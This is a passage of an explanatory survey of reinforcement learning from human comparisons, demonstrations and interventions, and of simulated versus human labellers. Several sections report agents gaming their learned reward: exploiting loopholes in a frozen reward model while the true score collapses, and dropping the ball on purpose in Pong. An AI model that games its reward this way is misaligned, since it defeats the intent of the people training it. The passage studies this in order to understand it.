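Each result with human answers came from a single run, whereas the results with the oracle and with the true reward were averages of five runs in the robotics tasks and three in Atari. Reinforcement learning results vary a lot, even between runs that differ only in their random numbers. Matthew Rahtz, who rebuilt the method as a side project, gives an example in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*. When he reran settings that had worked before on his simplest task, moving a dot to the centre of a square, only one of three runs succeeded.

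The failure in *Qbert* and the wins in *Enduro* and Ant could therefore be partly due to luck. The researchers gave good explanations for all three, but only after seeing the results. The claim that people were between half as efficient and equally efficient is also based on comparing single human runs with averages, so the range is only approximate. Researchers have since compared simulated teachers with a crowd.

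The human runs differed in other ways too. One of the researchers answered the questions for Reacher, a robot arm, and Cheetah, a running robot, because time was short. The researchers also gave all the answers for the backflip and the other new behaviours. Unlike the contractors, they knew how the algorithm worked. On Hopper, one contractor departed from the planned schedule, which made the agent's progress irregular.

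The standard robotics tasks penalise large torques, the turning forces at the robot's joints. Christiano and colleagues also removed this penalty from the true reward before making their comparisons, because people can't see torques in a video. This is reasonable for testing how well people can communicate a visible goal, but it means that "nearly matched the true reward" refers only to the part of the reward that people could see. A robot taught from video might move well but strain its motors, which people choosing between clips wouldn't notice.

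### Clip length, exact scores and early questions

Christiano and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered. They used oracle answers in all these tests, with 700 for each robotics task and 5,500 for nearly all the Atari runs.

In the robotics tasks, getting the same results with single frames instead of clips would have taken significantly more comparisons. Longer clips were generally more useful per answer but less useful per frame. People need a moment to understand what they are looking at, so cutting clips to less than a second or two barely reduced the time per answer. For longer clips, the time grew roughly in proportion to the length. The researchers aimed for the shortest clips for which this proportional relationship held.

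Christiano and colleagues also let the oracle give the exact total reward for each clip, and trained the model to predict these totals. Exact totals contain more information than a choice, since two totals are enough to work out which clip is better. Even so, comparisons worked much better in the robotics tasks. Christiano and colleagues think this is because the size of the rewards varied a lot, which made exact totals hard to predict, while a comparison only requires getting the order right. In Atari, where they had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither method was consistently better. The usefulness of advice therefore depends on what the learning program can do with it, as well as on how much information it contains.

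Asking all the questions at the start worked badly because the reward model was then trained only on clips of a beginner and learned only part of the true reward. In *Pong*, this sometimes produced agents that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so the rallies never ended. Leike and colleagues explain that once the answers stop, the model may overestimate the reward for behaviour nobody has judged, and the agent then seeks out that behaviour. If people keep answering, they can mark the behaviour down when it appears.

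A reward model can have the opposite gap if its training clips show too little bad behaviour. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained agents on a simulated running robot with simulated comparisons, then froze the reward model and used it to train new agents from scratch. They varied how much the original agent practised between questions, from one million steps in total to eight million, but kept the number of comparisons the same. With more practice, the original agent did better but the new agents did worse. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the clips came to show mostly good running, so the model learned too little about the clumsy movements every new agent starts with.

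Christiano and colleagues' agents, which learned alongside their reward models, performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. This shows that comparisons can teach an agent a task, but the researchers didn't test whether the resulting reward model could replace the true reward in training a new agent.

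## Showing the agent how: demonstrations and take-overs

In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player can explore for a long time without scoring. An agent that acts at random makes almost no progress, so a person comparing two clips of its play has little reason to prefer either. A demonstration gives the agent an example of behaviour it might never find alone.

For a video game, the demonstrator plays with a keyboard or gamepad while a program records the screen and the chosen action at every step. With a robot arm, the person can steer it by remote control or guide it through the task by hand. A person can also demonstrate a task without controlling the agent. In their 2021 survey, Zhang and colleagues describe a drone that learned to follow forest trails from recordings made by cameras that a hiker wore, with the hiker's walking direction used as the action.

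One way to use these recordings is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy what the demonstrator did in each recorded situation. The agent doesn't need a reward or any practice, but small errors compound. If the policy makes an unrecoverable mistake on 1% of steps, it has only a 13% chance of getting through 200 steps without one. Even a recoverable mistake can take it to a situation that the demonstrator never met. DAgger reduces this problem by letting the policy act and then asking the demonstrator what to do in the situations it reached.

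The other way, inverse reinforcement learning, is to infer a reward that would explain the demonstrator's choices and then train the agent to maximise it. On the nine-square board, a demonstration of north, north, east, east gives a copying agent no information about the three squares on the other route. An agent that correctly infers that the north-east corner is valuable can work out how to get there from any square. However, the same demonstration fits a reward for staying close to the north wall, so the program needs more demonstrations or further assumptions to choose between the two rewards.

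### Demonstrations and comparisons in nine Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues combined demonstrations with clip comparisons, so that the agent could start from a person's play and then improve on it. An expert game tester had recorded between three and nine episodes of each game. The agent never received the game's score. Training had four steps:

1. The agent learned from the demonstrations. The program adjusted its value estimates so that the demonstrator's action in each situation led every other action by a fixed margin.
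2. The agent played, and a person or an oracle compared 500 pairs of clips from its games, each clip lasting 1.7 seconds.
3. The program fitted a reward model to the answers, using the same formula as Christiano and colleagues. The agent then trained on the demonstrations again, now with the model's predicted rewards.
4. The agent played for 50 million steps while the labeller kept comparing new clips and the program kept updating the reward model. The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons.

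The demonstrations stayed in the agent's training data throughout. In one version, the program also paired early clips of the agent with clips from the demonstrations and automatically recorded the demonstration as better.

Agents without demonstrations made no progress in *Montezuma's Revenge* or *Private Eye*. In *Qbert*, agents with demonstrations and about 1,100 oracle comparisons did better than agents with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. A fifth of the recordings, typically a single episode, was enough for a significant improvement. In most of the other games the demonstrations made little difference.

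Demonstrations lowered the agent's scores in *Enduro*, where the demonstrator played rather badly and the program kept pushing the agent to imitate those choices. When Ibarz and colleagues weakened this push during training, scores improved in *Enduro* but fell in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent still depended on the demonstrations.

Comparisons also helped, as the combined method beat copying alone in at least seven of the nine games (seven according to the abstract, but *Private Eye* is the only exception in the results section). In that game, comparisons seriously damaged performance unless the program also used the demonstrations to generate labels.

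At the game's normal speed, the recordings for each game last between 12 and 84 minutes. Ibarz and colleagues assumed that a person gives 750 answers an hour, and at that rate 6,800 comparisons take about nine hours. They found that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

The number of available choices helps explain the saving. At each step, an Atari player picks one of 18 actions, which conveys at most 4.2 bits. The 20 minutes of *Montezuma's Revenge* therefore contain up to 75,000 bits, compared with about 10,800 for 6,800 comparisons with ties allowed. The real difference is much smaller, because a player who holds the joystick to the right for a second records the same action 15 times.

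### Human and simulated labellers

Most of these runs used an oracle that compared clips by their game score. Ibarz and colleagues also had contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning compare clips, in runs that included demonstrations. The contractors did better than the oracle only in *BeamRider*, clearly worse in *Breakout*, *Pong* and *Montezuma's Revenge*, and about as well in most other games. In *Qbert*, where people's answers had failed in 2017, the contractors did not do clearly worse than the oracle, but the learning algorithm had also changed.

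The contractors answered 5% to 10% of questions wrongly. When Ibarz and colleagues added random errors at that rate to the oracle's answers, performance fell only slightly in most games but a lot in *Montezuma's Revenge*. An oracle with random errors would therefore have predicted part of the result with human answers in that game.

In *Pong* and *Breakout*, the contractors gave priority to hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent sometimes dropped the ball on purpose because play then restarted with an easy hit. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, they marked down clips in which the explorer died, though the game's score doesn't penalise dying, and the agent became passive. They also favoured clips in which it seemed to explore in a particular direction, which was sensible but taught the agent to repeat fruitless movements.

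These human errors were systematic, and all came from judging by what looked like progress. The same habit may have helped in *BeamRider* and in Christiano and colleagues' *Enduro* experiment, so it isn't simply a flaw that a simulated user should leave out. Each human result again came from one run, compared with three for the oracle.

### Scores against the true reward

Ibarz and colleagues also list scores for agents that had the same demonstrations but learned from the true reward. The comparisons in this table came from the oracle, with extra labels generated from the demonstrations.

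| Game | Demonstrator | Agent with comparisons | Agent with true reward | Normalised return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BeamRider* | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 | 0.79 |
| *Breakout* | 38 | 85 | 310 | 0.27 |
| *Enduro* | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 | 0.62 |
| *Hero* | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 | 0.33 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 | 0.65 |
| *Pong* | −8 | 19 | 11 | – |
| *Private Eye* | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 | 1.22 |
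| *Qbert* | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 | 0.64 |
| *Seaquest* | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 | 0.04 |

*Pong* scores can be negative, so a ratio would mean little there. In the other games, the median normalised return is about 0.63.

Ibarz and colleagues warn that the two agents' results aren't directly comparable, because the oracle judged less than 1% of one agent's steps while the other agent received a reward at every step. They say an agent that saw the true reward on only 1% of its steps would do very badly. The objection is fair if the question is how much the agent learns from each judged step. But anyone hoping to replace a score with comparisons would be limited to a small share of the steps anyway, and would still want to know how far behind the agent ends up.

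The *Seaquest* agents never learned to surface for air. The researchers had replaced the end of the game with a small penalty, and an agent could earn more than the penalty by staying underwater and shooting. Comparisons also don't show how much better one clip is than another. A choice between clips with rewards of 10 and 11 produces the same label as a choice between clips with rewards of 10 and 100, so the model undervalued bringing divers to the surface compared with shooting enemies.

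The demonstrator's column shows that in *Montezuma's Revenge*, the person scored seven times as much as the agent that had both the demonstrations and the true reward. The recordings therefore contained a far better way to play than either agent learned from them. Small visual differences between the demonstrations and the agent's own games may be part of the reason. When Ibarz and colleagues accidentally covered the on-screen score slightly differently in the two, the agent's scores fell to zero in the games that relied most on demonstrations.

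### Loopholes in a frozen reward model

Ibarz and colleagues tested whether a finished reward model could train a new agent. They froze the model from the best run of each game and used it to train another agent from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better than the originals in any game, and they did much worse in *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. The researchers had expected the task to become easier because the reward model was already fully trained.

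In those three games, the predicted reward rose sharply during training while the actual score collapsed, because the agents had learned to repeat behaviour that the model overvalued. Ibarz and colleagues attribute this partly to imprecise timing. A model can predict the total reward over a long stretch of play quite well but assign it to slightly wrong moments, and an agent can learn to produce those moments repeatedly.

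This probably didn't require human mistakes. The researchers could choose the best of several runs only when the oracle gave the answers. The loopholes caused lasting trouble only after the comparisons had stopped, which fits Leike and colleagues' explanation of why people need to keep answering.

### Artificial demonstrations as a substitute

Researchers simulate demonstrators as well as labellers, usually by training an agent on the true reward and recording its play. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) tested whether conclusions from such recordings also apply to human demonstrations. They trained more than 500,000 agents on ten combinations of task and demonstrator, varying more than 50 design choices.

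In adversarial imitation learning, a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the agent's. It outputs D, the probability that a given step came from the demonstrator, and the program converts D into a reward for the agent. Two common conversions are

r = −ln(1 − D)

r = ln D − ln(1 − D)

If D is 0.9, the two conversions give similar rewards, 2.3 and 2.2. If the step looks nothing like the demonstrator's and D is 0.01, the first gives 0.01 and the second −4.6. The second conversion therefore punishes the agent heavily for anything the demonstrator wouldn't do.

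That conversion worked best with artificial demonstrations, and the first worked best with human ones. The comparison used two tasks for a simulated five-fingered hand, opening a door and hammering a nail. The discriminator also worked better when it was given the demonstrator's actions if the demonstrator was an agent, but worked better with only the resulting states if the demonstrator was a person. With human data it needed to be smaller and to learn more slowly, presumably because it otherwise learned to detect the person's quirks.

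Orsini and colleagues suggest several reasons. People sometimes pause to think, so the most common recorded action in a state may be to do nothing. The human demonstrators also decided when they had finished, whereas each of the agent's episodes lasted exactly 200 steps. An agent that has to move at a different speed can't match the recording exactly, so a conversion with severe penalties punishes it for something it can't change.

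The last of these comes more from how the researchers collected the data than from people, since a program that stopped when it had finished would create the same mismatch. Some of the human hammering recordings also had low returns and may have been failures. Orsini and colleagues acknowledge that two tasks are too few to show which conversion suits human data in general, but the results do show that the best method can depend on who made the demonstrations.

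*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) found a similar reversal with simulated robot arms. The machine-generated data came from an agent saved at various points during its training, so it mixed good and poor attempts. The human data came from people controlling the arms remotely. For each task, one experienced operator gave 200 demonstrations, and six operators with varying experience together gave 300.

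The researchers then trained policies on the recordings alone. Simple copying used only the current situation, while copying with memory also used what had just happened. A third method, BCQ, a form of offline reinforcement learning, also used a recorded reward for completing the task to identify which actions were worth repeating. The success rates, averaged over three runs, were as follows.

| Task and source of the data | Simple copying | Copying with memory | BCQ |
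|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube, machine | 65% | 71% | 91% |
| Move a can, machine | 65% | 69% | 75% |
| Move a can, one expert | 95% | 100% | 89% |
| Move a can, six people | 86% | 100% | 63% |
| Fit a nut on a rod, one expert | 79% | 84% | 50% |
| Fit a nut on a rod, six people | 53% | 78% | 14% |

Testing only on machine-generated data would have led to choosing BCQ, which was the worst of the three methods on both harder human datasets. This reversal doesn't hold for every algorithm that uses reward. CQL, another offline method, did badly on most of the human data but also scored only 1% on the machine-generated can task.

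Mandlekar and colleagues attribute the value of memory to how people act. A person's next move depends on the arm's current position, what they have just tried, and the device in their hand, whereas a saved agent responds only to what it currently observes. People also differ in skill and strategy.

The machine's data contained more failures, so the reward could separate good attempts from bad ones, but this can't be the whole reason BCQ did well on it. In one test, a human operator moved the can successfully from 100 starting positions and deliberately threw it out of the bin from the same 100. With this data, BCQ still succeeded only 45% of the time, compared with 64% for simple copying and 70% for copying with memory.

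The operators' skill also mattered. On the nut task, copying with memory reached 66% success from 100 demonstrations by the two better operators and 39% from 100 by the two worst. Adding the worst operators' demonstrations to the better ones raised the success of copying with memory to 73% but lowered that of simple copying from 59% to 47%. The same poor demonstrations helped one method and hurt the other, which would be hard to represent with a simulated demonstrator that has one adjustable error rate.

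Mandlekar and colleagues also had no machine-generated data for the harder tasks, because their reinforcement learning algorithm couldn't solve them from the true reward, even after substantial tuning. In one of these tasks, two robot arms have to pass a hammer between them. A policy with memory, trained to copy one expert's demonstrations, succeeded 71% of the time. Researchers still use the human recordings as a test, for example in *RoMAN-Flow* (2026).

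### Taking over from a robot

A demonstrator who records everything in advance has to guess where the agent will need help. With an intervention, the person waits until the agent goes wrong. In some methods the person only blocks an action, which *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) compares to strong negative feedback. In a take-over, the person also shows the agent how to recover.

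In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) used take-overs to train real robot arms. The operator of their system, HIL-SERL, first steers the robot by remote control to collect about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. A network trained on these images then rewards the robot when it detects that the task is complete, replacing a programmed score. The network is usually more than 95% accurate, and the operator can add examples to fix its mistakes.

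The operator next records 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the robot starts practising. When the robot gets stuck or is about to go wrong, the operator takes over with a SpaceMouse, a 3D mouse, and then hands control back. The program keeps human demonstrations in one store and the robot's practice in another, and draws half of every training batch from each store. It puts the operator's corrections in both stores but the robot's own moves only in the second, so the corrections influence training out of proportion to their number.

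Take-overs are long and frequent at first, then become shorter and rarer as the robot improves. Luo and colleagues advise against repeatedly steering the robot all the way to success, because this makes its value estimates too high. Presumably the program learns from successes that started in positions where the robot would have failed on its own.

The robots learned to assemble parts of a computer, a car dashboard and an IKEA shelf, among other tasks. They reached 100% success on every task, mostly after 1 to 2.5 hours of training, though fitting a timing belt with two arms took six hours. These rates come from 100 trials per task (ten for the whole shelf). They measure how reliable the finished policies are, but not how often training would produce policies this reliable.

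Luo and colleagues removed parts of the method on three tasks:

| Task | Copying, no reward | Reward and 200 demonstrations, no take-overs | Full system | Training time, full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 29% | 48% | 100% | 1.5 hours |
| Assemble a dashboard | 41% | 0% | 100% | 2 hours |
| Flip an object in a pan | 46% | 100% | 100% | 1 hour |

In the first two tasks, the copying policies learned from as many practice episodes as the full system, with a comparable number of take-overs. For flipping, they learned from 200 demonstrations. A robot trained with only the reward, without demonstrations or take-overs, scored 0% on all three tasks. The comparison doesn't include training times without take-overs, so it shows how much take-overs improved the robots' success but not how many hours they saved.

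The zeros show that a demonstration conveys information this reward doesn't. The success detector gives the same reward to a robot waving its arm in the air as to one that has nearly inserted the card. Until the robot succeeds once, it can't learn from the reward which was closer. A demonstration takes it through the intermediate positions, and a take-over shows it how to recover from the particular mistakes it makes.

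The copying results show the reverse. A recording of a hesitant operator contains both the hesitation and the useful movements, with nothing to mark which is which. The reward helps separate them because the discount factor makes later success worth less. If the robot takes ten steps a second and the discount factor is 0.99, success after 8.3 seconds (the average for the copying policy with the memory card) is worth 0.43 at the start, and success after 4.8 seconds (the average for the full system) is worth 0.62. Training on the reward therefore favors dropping movements that don't help, even if the operator always made them.

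Take-overs weren't useful for every task. Luo and colleagues considered them impractical for knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip, which the robot learned from 30 demonstrations and its own practice. Flipping is also too fast for corrections to help much, and the robot did equally well at it without them.

### Fewer take-overs, and automatic ones

Later researchers have mostly tried to get the same results with less human help. *UniIntervene* (2026) added its method to HIL-SERL on five real tasks, raising average success from 81% to 88% and cutting the rate of human intervention from 34.3% to 14.6%. HIL-SERL's 81% here also shows that the perfect scores of 2024 were specific to those tasks and that laboratory. *Res-HIL* (2026) reached high success earlier than HIL-SERL and with fewer interventions, although the two ended up about equal on its harder peg-in-hole task.

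In such comparisons, *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) counts an episode as a success only if the robot completes it without help, since a policy can otherwise get credit for the operator's work.

*GAINS* (2026) describes real interventions as often delayed, inconsistent or noisy. *BEE* (2026) adds that people correct a robot consistently along some dimensions of movement and variably along others. Its program learns to distinguish the two, keeps the robot close to the human correction along the consistent dimensions, and gives it more freedom along the variable ones. It averaged 91.2% success on three real tasks and one simulated task, against 57.5% and 42.1% for two other methods. A simulated operator with equal random noise in every direction would lack the pattern this method relies on.

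*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is the most direct test of a simulated operator. Its system, AutoSERL, uses a single demonstration to intervene automatically. On five of six real tasks, it reached 100% success in no more training time than HIL-SERL, which had 20 demonstrations and a human operator. At least on tasks that one demonstration can cover, much of the benefit of a take-over may come from returning the robot to a known route, which doesn't require a person's judgement at the time.

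## Simulated teachers tested against a crowd

The usual oracle for comparisons always picks the clip with more true reward, whereas people hesitate, press the wrong key, and may remember the end of a clip better than its beginning. *B-Pref*, by Lee and colleagues, provides a simulated user with such faults so that researchers can test which learning methods work despite them. In 2024, researchers at Apple ran a more basic test, comparing the usual oracle with a large crowd of real people.

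### A simulated user with adjustable faults

The *B-Pref* program answers from the true reward, but five settings control how it does so. For each pair of clips, it works through these steps:

1. If both clips earn less than a threshold δ_skip, the program declines to answer, like a person who sees nothing worth choosing.
2. If the two totals differ by less than a threshold δ_equal, it declares a tie.
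3. Otherwise it picks one of the clips at random, with probabilities that favour the better one.
4. With probability ε, it then reports the other clip, like a person who presses the wrong key.

The probability of picking clip A in the third step is

P(A) = e^(β S(A)) / (e^(β S(A)) + e^(β S(B)))

S(A) = γ^(H−1) r₁ + γ^(H−2) r₂ + … + r_H

H is the number of steps in the clip, and r₁ to r_H are the rewards for each step. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with two additions. The constant β sets how consistent the user is. At β = 0 the user picks at random, and as β grows, the probability of picking the clip with the larger S approaches 100%. If S is 3 for clip A and 1 for clip B, a user with β = 1 picks A 88% of the time, and one with β = 0.1 picks it 55% of the time.

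A discount γ below 1 makes the user short-sighted, giving later steps in a clip more weight. If γ is 1, every step counts equally. If it is 0.9, the first step of a 50-step clip counts 0.6% as much as the last, and the final seven steps carry just over half the weight.

Lee and colleagues tested one fault at a time, with β = 1 for the noisy user, ε = 0.1 for the mistaken user and γ = 0.9 for the short-sighted user. The noisy user's error rate falls as the gap between the totals grows, from 38% at half a point to less than 1% at five points. The mistaken user errs on one question in ten, however obvious the answer is.

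For the undecided and unwilling users, each threshold was 10% of the agent's average reward over the length of a clip, so the thresholds rose as the agent improved. If an agent averages 400 points in a 1,000-step episode, it averages 20 points per 50-step clip, and the undecided user declares a tie when two clips differ by less than 2 points. Once the agent averages 800 points, the threshold is 4.

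### What the faults cost

The tests used walking tasks for a two-legged and a four-legged robot, and two tasks for a robot arm. Lee and colleagues trained agents with two algorithms, PrefPPO and PEBBLE. PrefPPO is their updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method. PEBBLE first lets the agent explore without reward, so that the first clips show more varied behaviour. It also recalculates the rewards for all the agent's past experience whenever the reward model changes.

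Wrong answers did the most obvious damage. Both algorithms often performed poorly with the noisy and mistaken users, but did fairly well with the oracle, the undecided user and the unwilling user. Lee and colleagues reported the scores only as charts and learning curves, so the paper doesn't give exact figures for how much each fault lowered them. They don't discuss the short-sighted user separately.

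On the four-legged robot, the undecided and unwilling users taught the agents better than the oracle did. Lee and colleagues don't explain this, but one possible reason for the undecided user's advantage is that the oracle always chooses a side, which teaches the reward model to exaggerate tiny differences. If one clip earns 20.1 points and another 20.0, the oracle prefers the first, and the training loss keeps falling as the model's predicted totals for the two clips move further apart. If the undecided user calls the clips a tie, the loss is smallest when the model gives both the same total.

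Useful questions can also produce ties. On the same robot, questions about the clips the reward model was most uncertain about led to more ties than questions about randomly chosen clips, but also to higher returns for the agents.

Lee and colleagues also tried to protect the reward model from mistakes by training it on softened labels, which mark each answer as slightly uncertain. Softening the labels, which is close to the 10% allowance for random answers that Christiano and colleagues used, made little difference with the mistaken user.

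Later researchers have used the mistaken user to test new methods under harsher conditions. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) raised the share of wrong answers from 10% to 20% and then 40%. If mistakes are random, a choice between two clips provides at most 0.53 bits of information at 10% and 0.03 bits at 40%, so an agent would need about 18 times as many answers at the higher rate to get the same amount of information.

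*B-Pref* didn't involve any people, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a single fault may not match how a person really behaves. They suggest combining several faults to simulate more complex users.

### Crowds of simulated users

In *Crowd-PrefRL*, Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) combined faults in this way to simulate crowds. They chose each simulated user's settings at random, with γ between 0.98 and 1, β between 0.1 and 10, and ε between 0 and 0.2. Most of these users were wrong 15% to 40% of the time, close to the 12% to 37% that an earlier study found in people.

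The simplest way to combine a crowd's answers is a majority vote. If seven users are each wrong 25% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is wrong only 7% of the time. With 15 such users, the figure falls below 2%.

A majority vote gives careless and careful users equal weight. Chhan and colleagues instead used the Spectral Meta-Learner, a method from 2014 that estimates each user's reliability without knowing any correct answers. If users make mistakes independently, two of them tend to agree only because both are right, so a user who often agrees with the others is probably reliable.

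The program builds a covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of users votes together. The leading eigenvector of this matrix gives each user i a weight v_i, which is roughly proportional to how far that user's accuracy exceeds chance. If f_i is +1 when user i chooses clip A and −1 when they choose clip B, the crowd's answer is the sign of

Σ v_i f_i

For example, suppose one user is right 90% of the time and two others are right 65% of the time. Their weights are in the ratio 0.8 to 0.3 to 0.3. If the first user chooses A and the others choose B, the sum is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the program chooses A even though the majority chose B.

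In most cases, agents trained on the weighted votes did better than those trained on majority votes or any single user's answers, especially when users differed a lot in reliability. Chhan and colleagues describe these results as preliminary. The weights can also reveal a minority of users who consistently want something different from everyone else.

Voting works well with a crowd of simulated users because the program draws each user's errors separately. It can't correct a mistake that most people share. Ibarz and colleagues' contractors, for example, preferred hitting the ball to scoring points.

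### Fifty people for every pair of clips

For *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024), Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues recruited 2,033 people in 46 countries to judge clips of the walker, a simulated two-legged robot that had to learn to stand, walk or run. For each task, the researchers trained one set of agents on the crowd's answers, one on an oracle's answers and one on the true reward.

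All the agents first explored for 10,000 steps without any information about the task. The researchers then collected comparisons in ten rounds, one every 20,000 steps. Fifty people judged each pair of clips after reading a description of the task. They chose from the same four answers as in the 2017 experiment, and the most common answer became the label.

The researchers sent the crowd 200 pairs per round but used only 100 to update the reward model. The extra pairs let them discard those that most people couldn't judge, of which there were never more than 27. Each agent therefore learned from 1,000 labelled pairs. The last round came at step 190,000, and the agents then trained to step 500,000 without further answers.

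Apart from the labels, training was the same for the crowd's agents and the oracle's, and the researchers averaged the results over ten runs.

Each human label in this experiment is the majority answer of a crowd, so the experiment tests whether the oracle predicts that majority. One person answering 1,000 questions might do worse. The 1,000 labels behind each agent represent 50,000 individual answers, which would take about 56 hours at four seconds each, the typical pace of the contractors in 2017.

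Metcalf and colleagues measured the normalised return throughout training instead of only at the end, and averaged it over the periods below.

| Steps | Source of labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 190,000 | Crowd | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 0 to 190,000 | Oracle | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| 190,000 to 500,000 | Crowd | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 190,000 to 500,000 | Oracle | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
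| Whole run | Crowd | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Whole run | Oracle | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.53 |

Until the last round of questions, the oracle's results matched the crowd's almost exactly. After that, the oracle's agents did better than the crowd's at all three tasks. The standard deviations for this period were only 0.03 to 0.05, so the gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. The biggest gap was in standing, the easiest task, where the crowd's agents barely improved and the oracle's came close to matching the true reward.

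### People ahead after one round

The first round gives the fairest comparison of the crowd and the oracle, because both labelled the same clips. In later rounds, each agent produced its own clips, so the crowd and the oracle judged different behaviour.

Metcalf and colleagues trained agents for 20,000 steps using only the labels from the first round. Agents taught by the crowd had normalised returns of 0.66 for standing, 0.87 for walking and 1.01 for running, compared with 0.54, 0.69 and 0.96 for agents taught by the oracle.

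The ratio for running is close to 1, at 1.01, because both agents were still poor at the task, so it doesn't mean that the robot could run. Running is the hardest of the three tasks, so the agent trained on the true reward had presumably made little progress after so few steps.

People called some pairs ties, but the oracle never did, because two sums of true reward are almost never exactly equal. Metcalf and colleagues think these weaker preferences explain the crowd's early lead. Early clips mostly showed a robot moving without much structure, so a tie was often reasonable. Their explanation fits the success of *B-Pref*'s undecided user on the four-legged robot. But their experiment didn't include an undecided simulated user, so it's unclear whether ties alone would have closed the gap.

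### Agreement did not predict performance

In the first round, the crowd's label matched the oracle's on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. Higher label agreement did not mean more similar agent scores, which differed by 0.18 for walking and only 0.05 for running.

One reason is that a tie counts as a disagreement even when it gives the reward model useful information. Some disagreements also affect the agent much more than others. The gap in running may also be small because none of those agents had learned much. Three tasks are too few to establish that agreement is irrelevant, but they show that a simulated user can disagree with people on four questions in ten and still produce a similar score.

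Agreement among the people was no better a guide to how well they taught. Metcalf and colleagues measured it with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. The crowd taught better than the oracle when its members agreed least, but fell behind after they agreed most.

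The researchers also tested whether keeping only the 100 pairs on which people agreed most would improve the first round's labels. The normalised returns were as follows.

| Pairs used for training | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Random choice | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Removing the disputed pairs made the agents worse at standing and walking, and training only on disputed pairs made them worse still. Pairs that nearly everyone judges the same way are probably obvious, so a reward model trained only on them may learn little about less obvious cases.

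### Why the crowd fell behind

Metcalf and colleagues think people struggled to guide the agent once its behaviour was close to the goal. When every clip shows a robot standing almost correctly, a person may see no difference, but the oracle can still detect a difference of a tenth of a point. The oracle always picks one clip over the other, which would then be a weakness early in training and an advantage later.

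The evidence for this is mixed. For walking, the crowd agreed with the oracle less often in the last two rounds, which fits the explanation. For standing and running, agreement with the oracle rose slightly, yet those agents fell behind too. The rise in agreement among people also suggests that they found the later questions easier, as Metcalf and colleagues point out.

Standing fits the explanation worst. In the later rounds, people agreed with each other more about standing than about the other tasks, but over all of training they agreed with the oracle least about standing. Random mistakes can't easily explain this, because taking the majority view of 50 people cancels most of them out. The crowd may have been looking for something that the true reward doesn't measure. If so, some of the gap between 0.61 and 0.96 comes from scoring the agents people trained by the oracle's standard.

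The gap may also have opened because the reward model stopped changing. It appeared when the questions stopped at step 190,000, and the agents then trained for another 310,000 steps on the fixed model. Ibarz and colleagues found that agents can learn to exploit the errors of a frozen reward model. Metcalf and colleagues say the crowd's reward models generalised less well to behaviour they hadn't seen, but the experiment can't separate the effect of poor answers in the last rounds from the effect of having no later answers to correct the model. Continuing the questions beyond step 190,000 would help to separate them.

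The crowd's walking agent also learned a gait that is a run, because both of the robot's feet leave the ground at the same time in the researchers' example. The researchers couldn't tell whether the running agent's feet did the same, and they note that the two gaits may technically be reversed.

The walking agents still averaged 0.80 in the later period, so the true reward apparently didn't penalise the way they moved much either. People could choose only between the two clips they were shown, so they could have favoured a proper walk only if they had seen one. It's unclear whether they overlooked the difference or never had a better clip to choose.

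### Does the better method stay better?

Researchers often use simulated users to decide which of two learning methods is better. Metcalf and colleagues used only one method, so their experiment doesn't show whether methods would rank the same with the oracle as with people. Two smaller studies test this.

Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to ask people fewer questions. Before asking anything, the program records an agent acting at random and trains the reward model to give all of that behaviour the lowest possible reward. The agent is also trained briefly on this data, so that people's first answers aren't about more random behaviour.

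The researchers added this step to four existing algorithms and tested them on nine tasks with a simulated user. The step significantly improved learning in 23 of the 36 combinations and never made it significantly worse. They then had 16 people teach agents to swing up a pendulum or a pole on a cart, using 40 or 48 comparisons. The new method again beat PEBBLE in both tasks, and on the cart task it performed about as well with people as with the simulated user. Twelve of the 16 participants had a background in AI or machine learning, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the method works with other people, although the researchers found no significant difference between groups.

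Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, ran a similar test with ratings. In their method, R4, a person watches one clip at a time and puts it in a class such as "bad", "neutral" or "good". The program takes one clip from each class, ranks the clips by the return its reward model predicts, and trains the model to reduce the mean squared difference between the ranks and the ratings. For example, if a person rates three clips 1, 2 and 0, and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or about 0.67.

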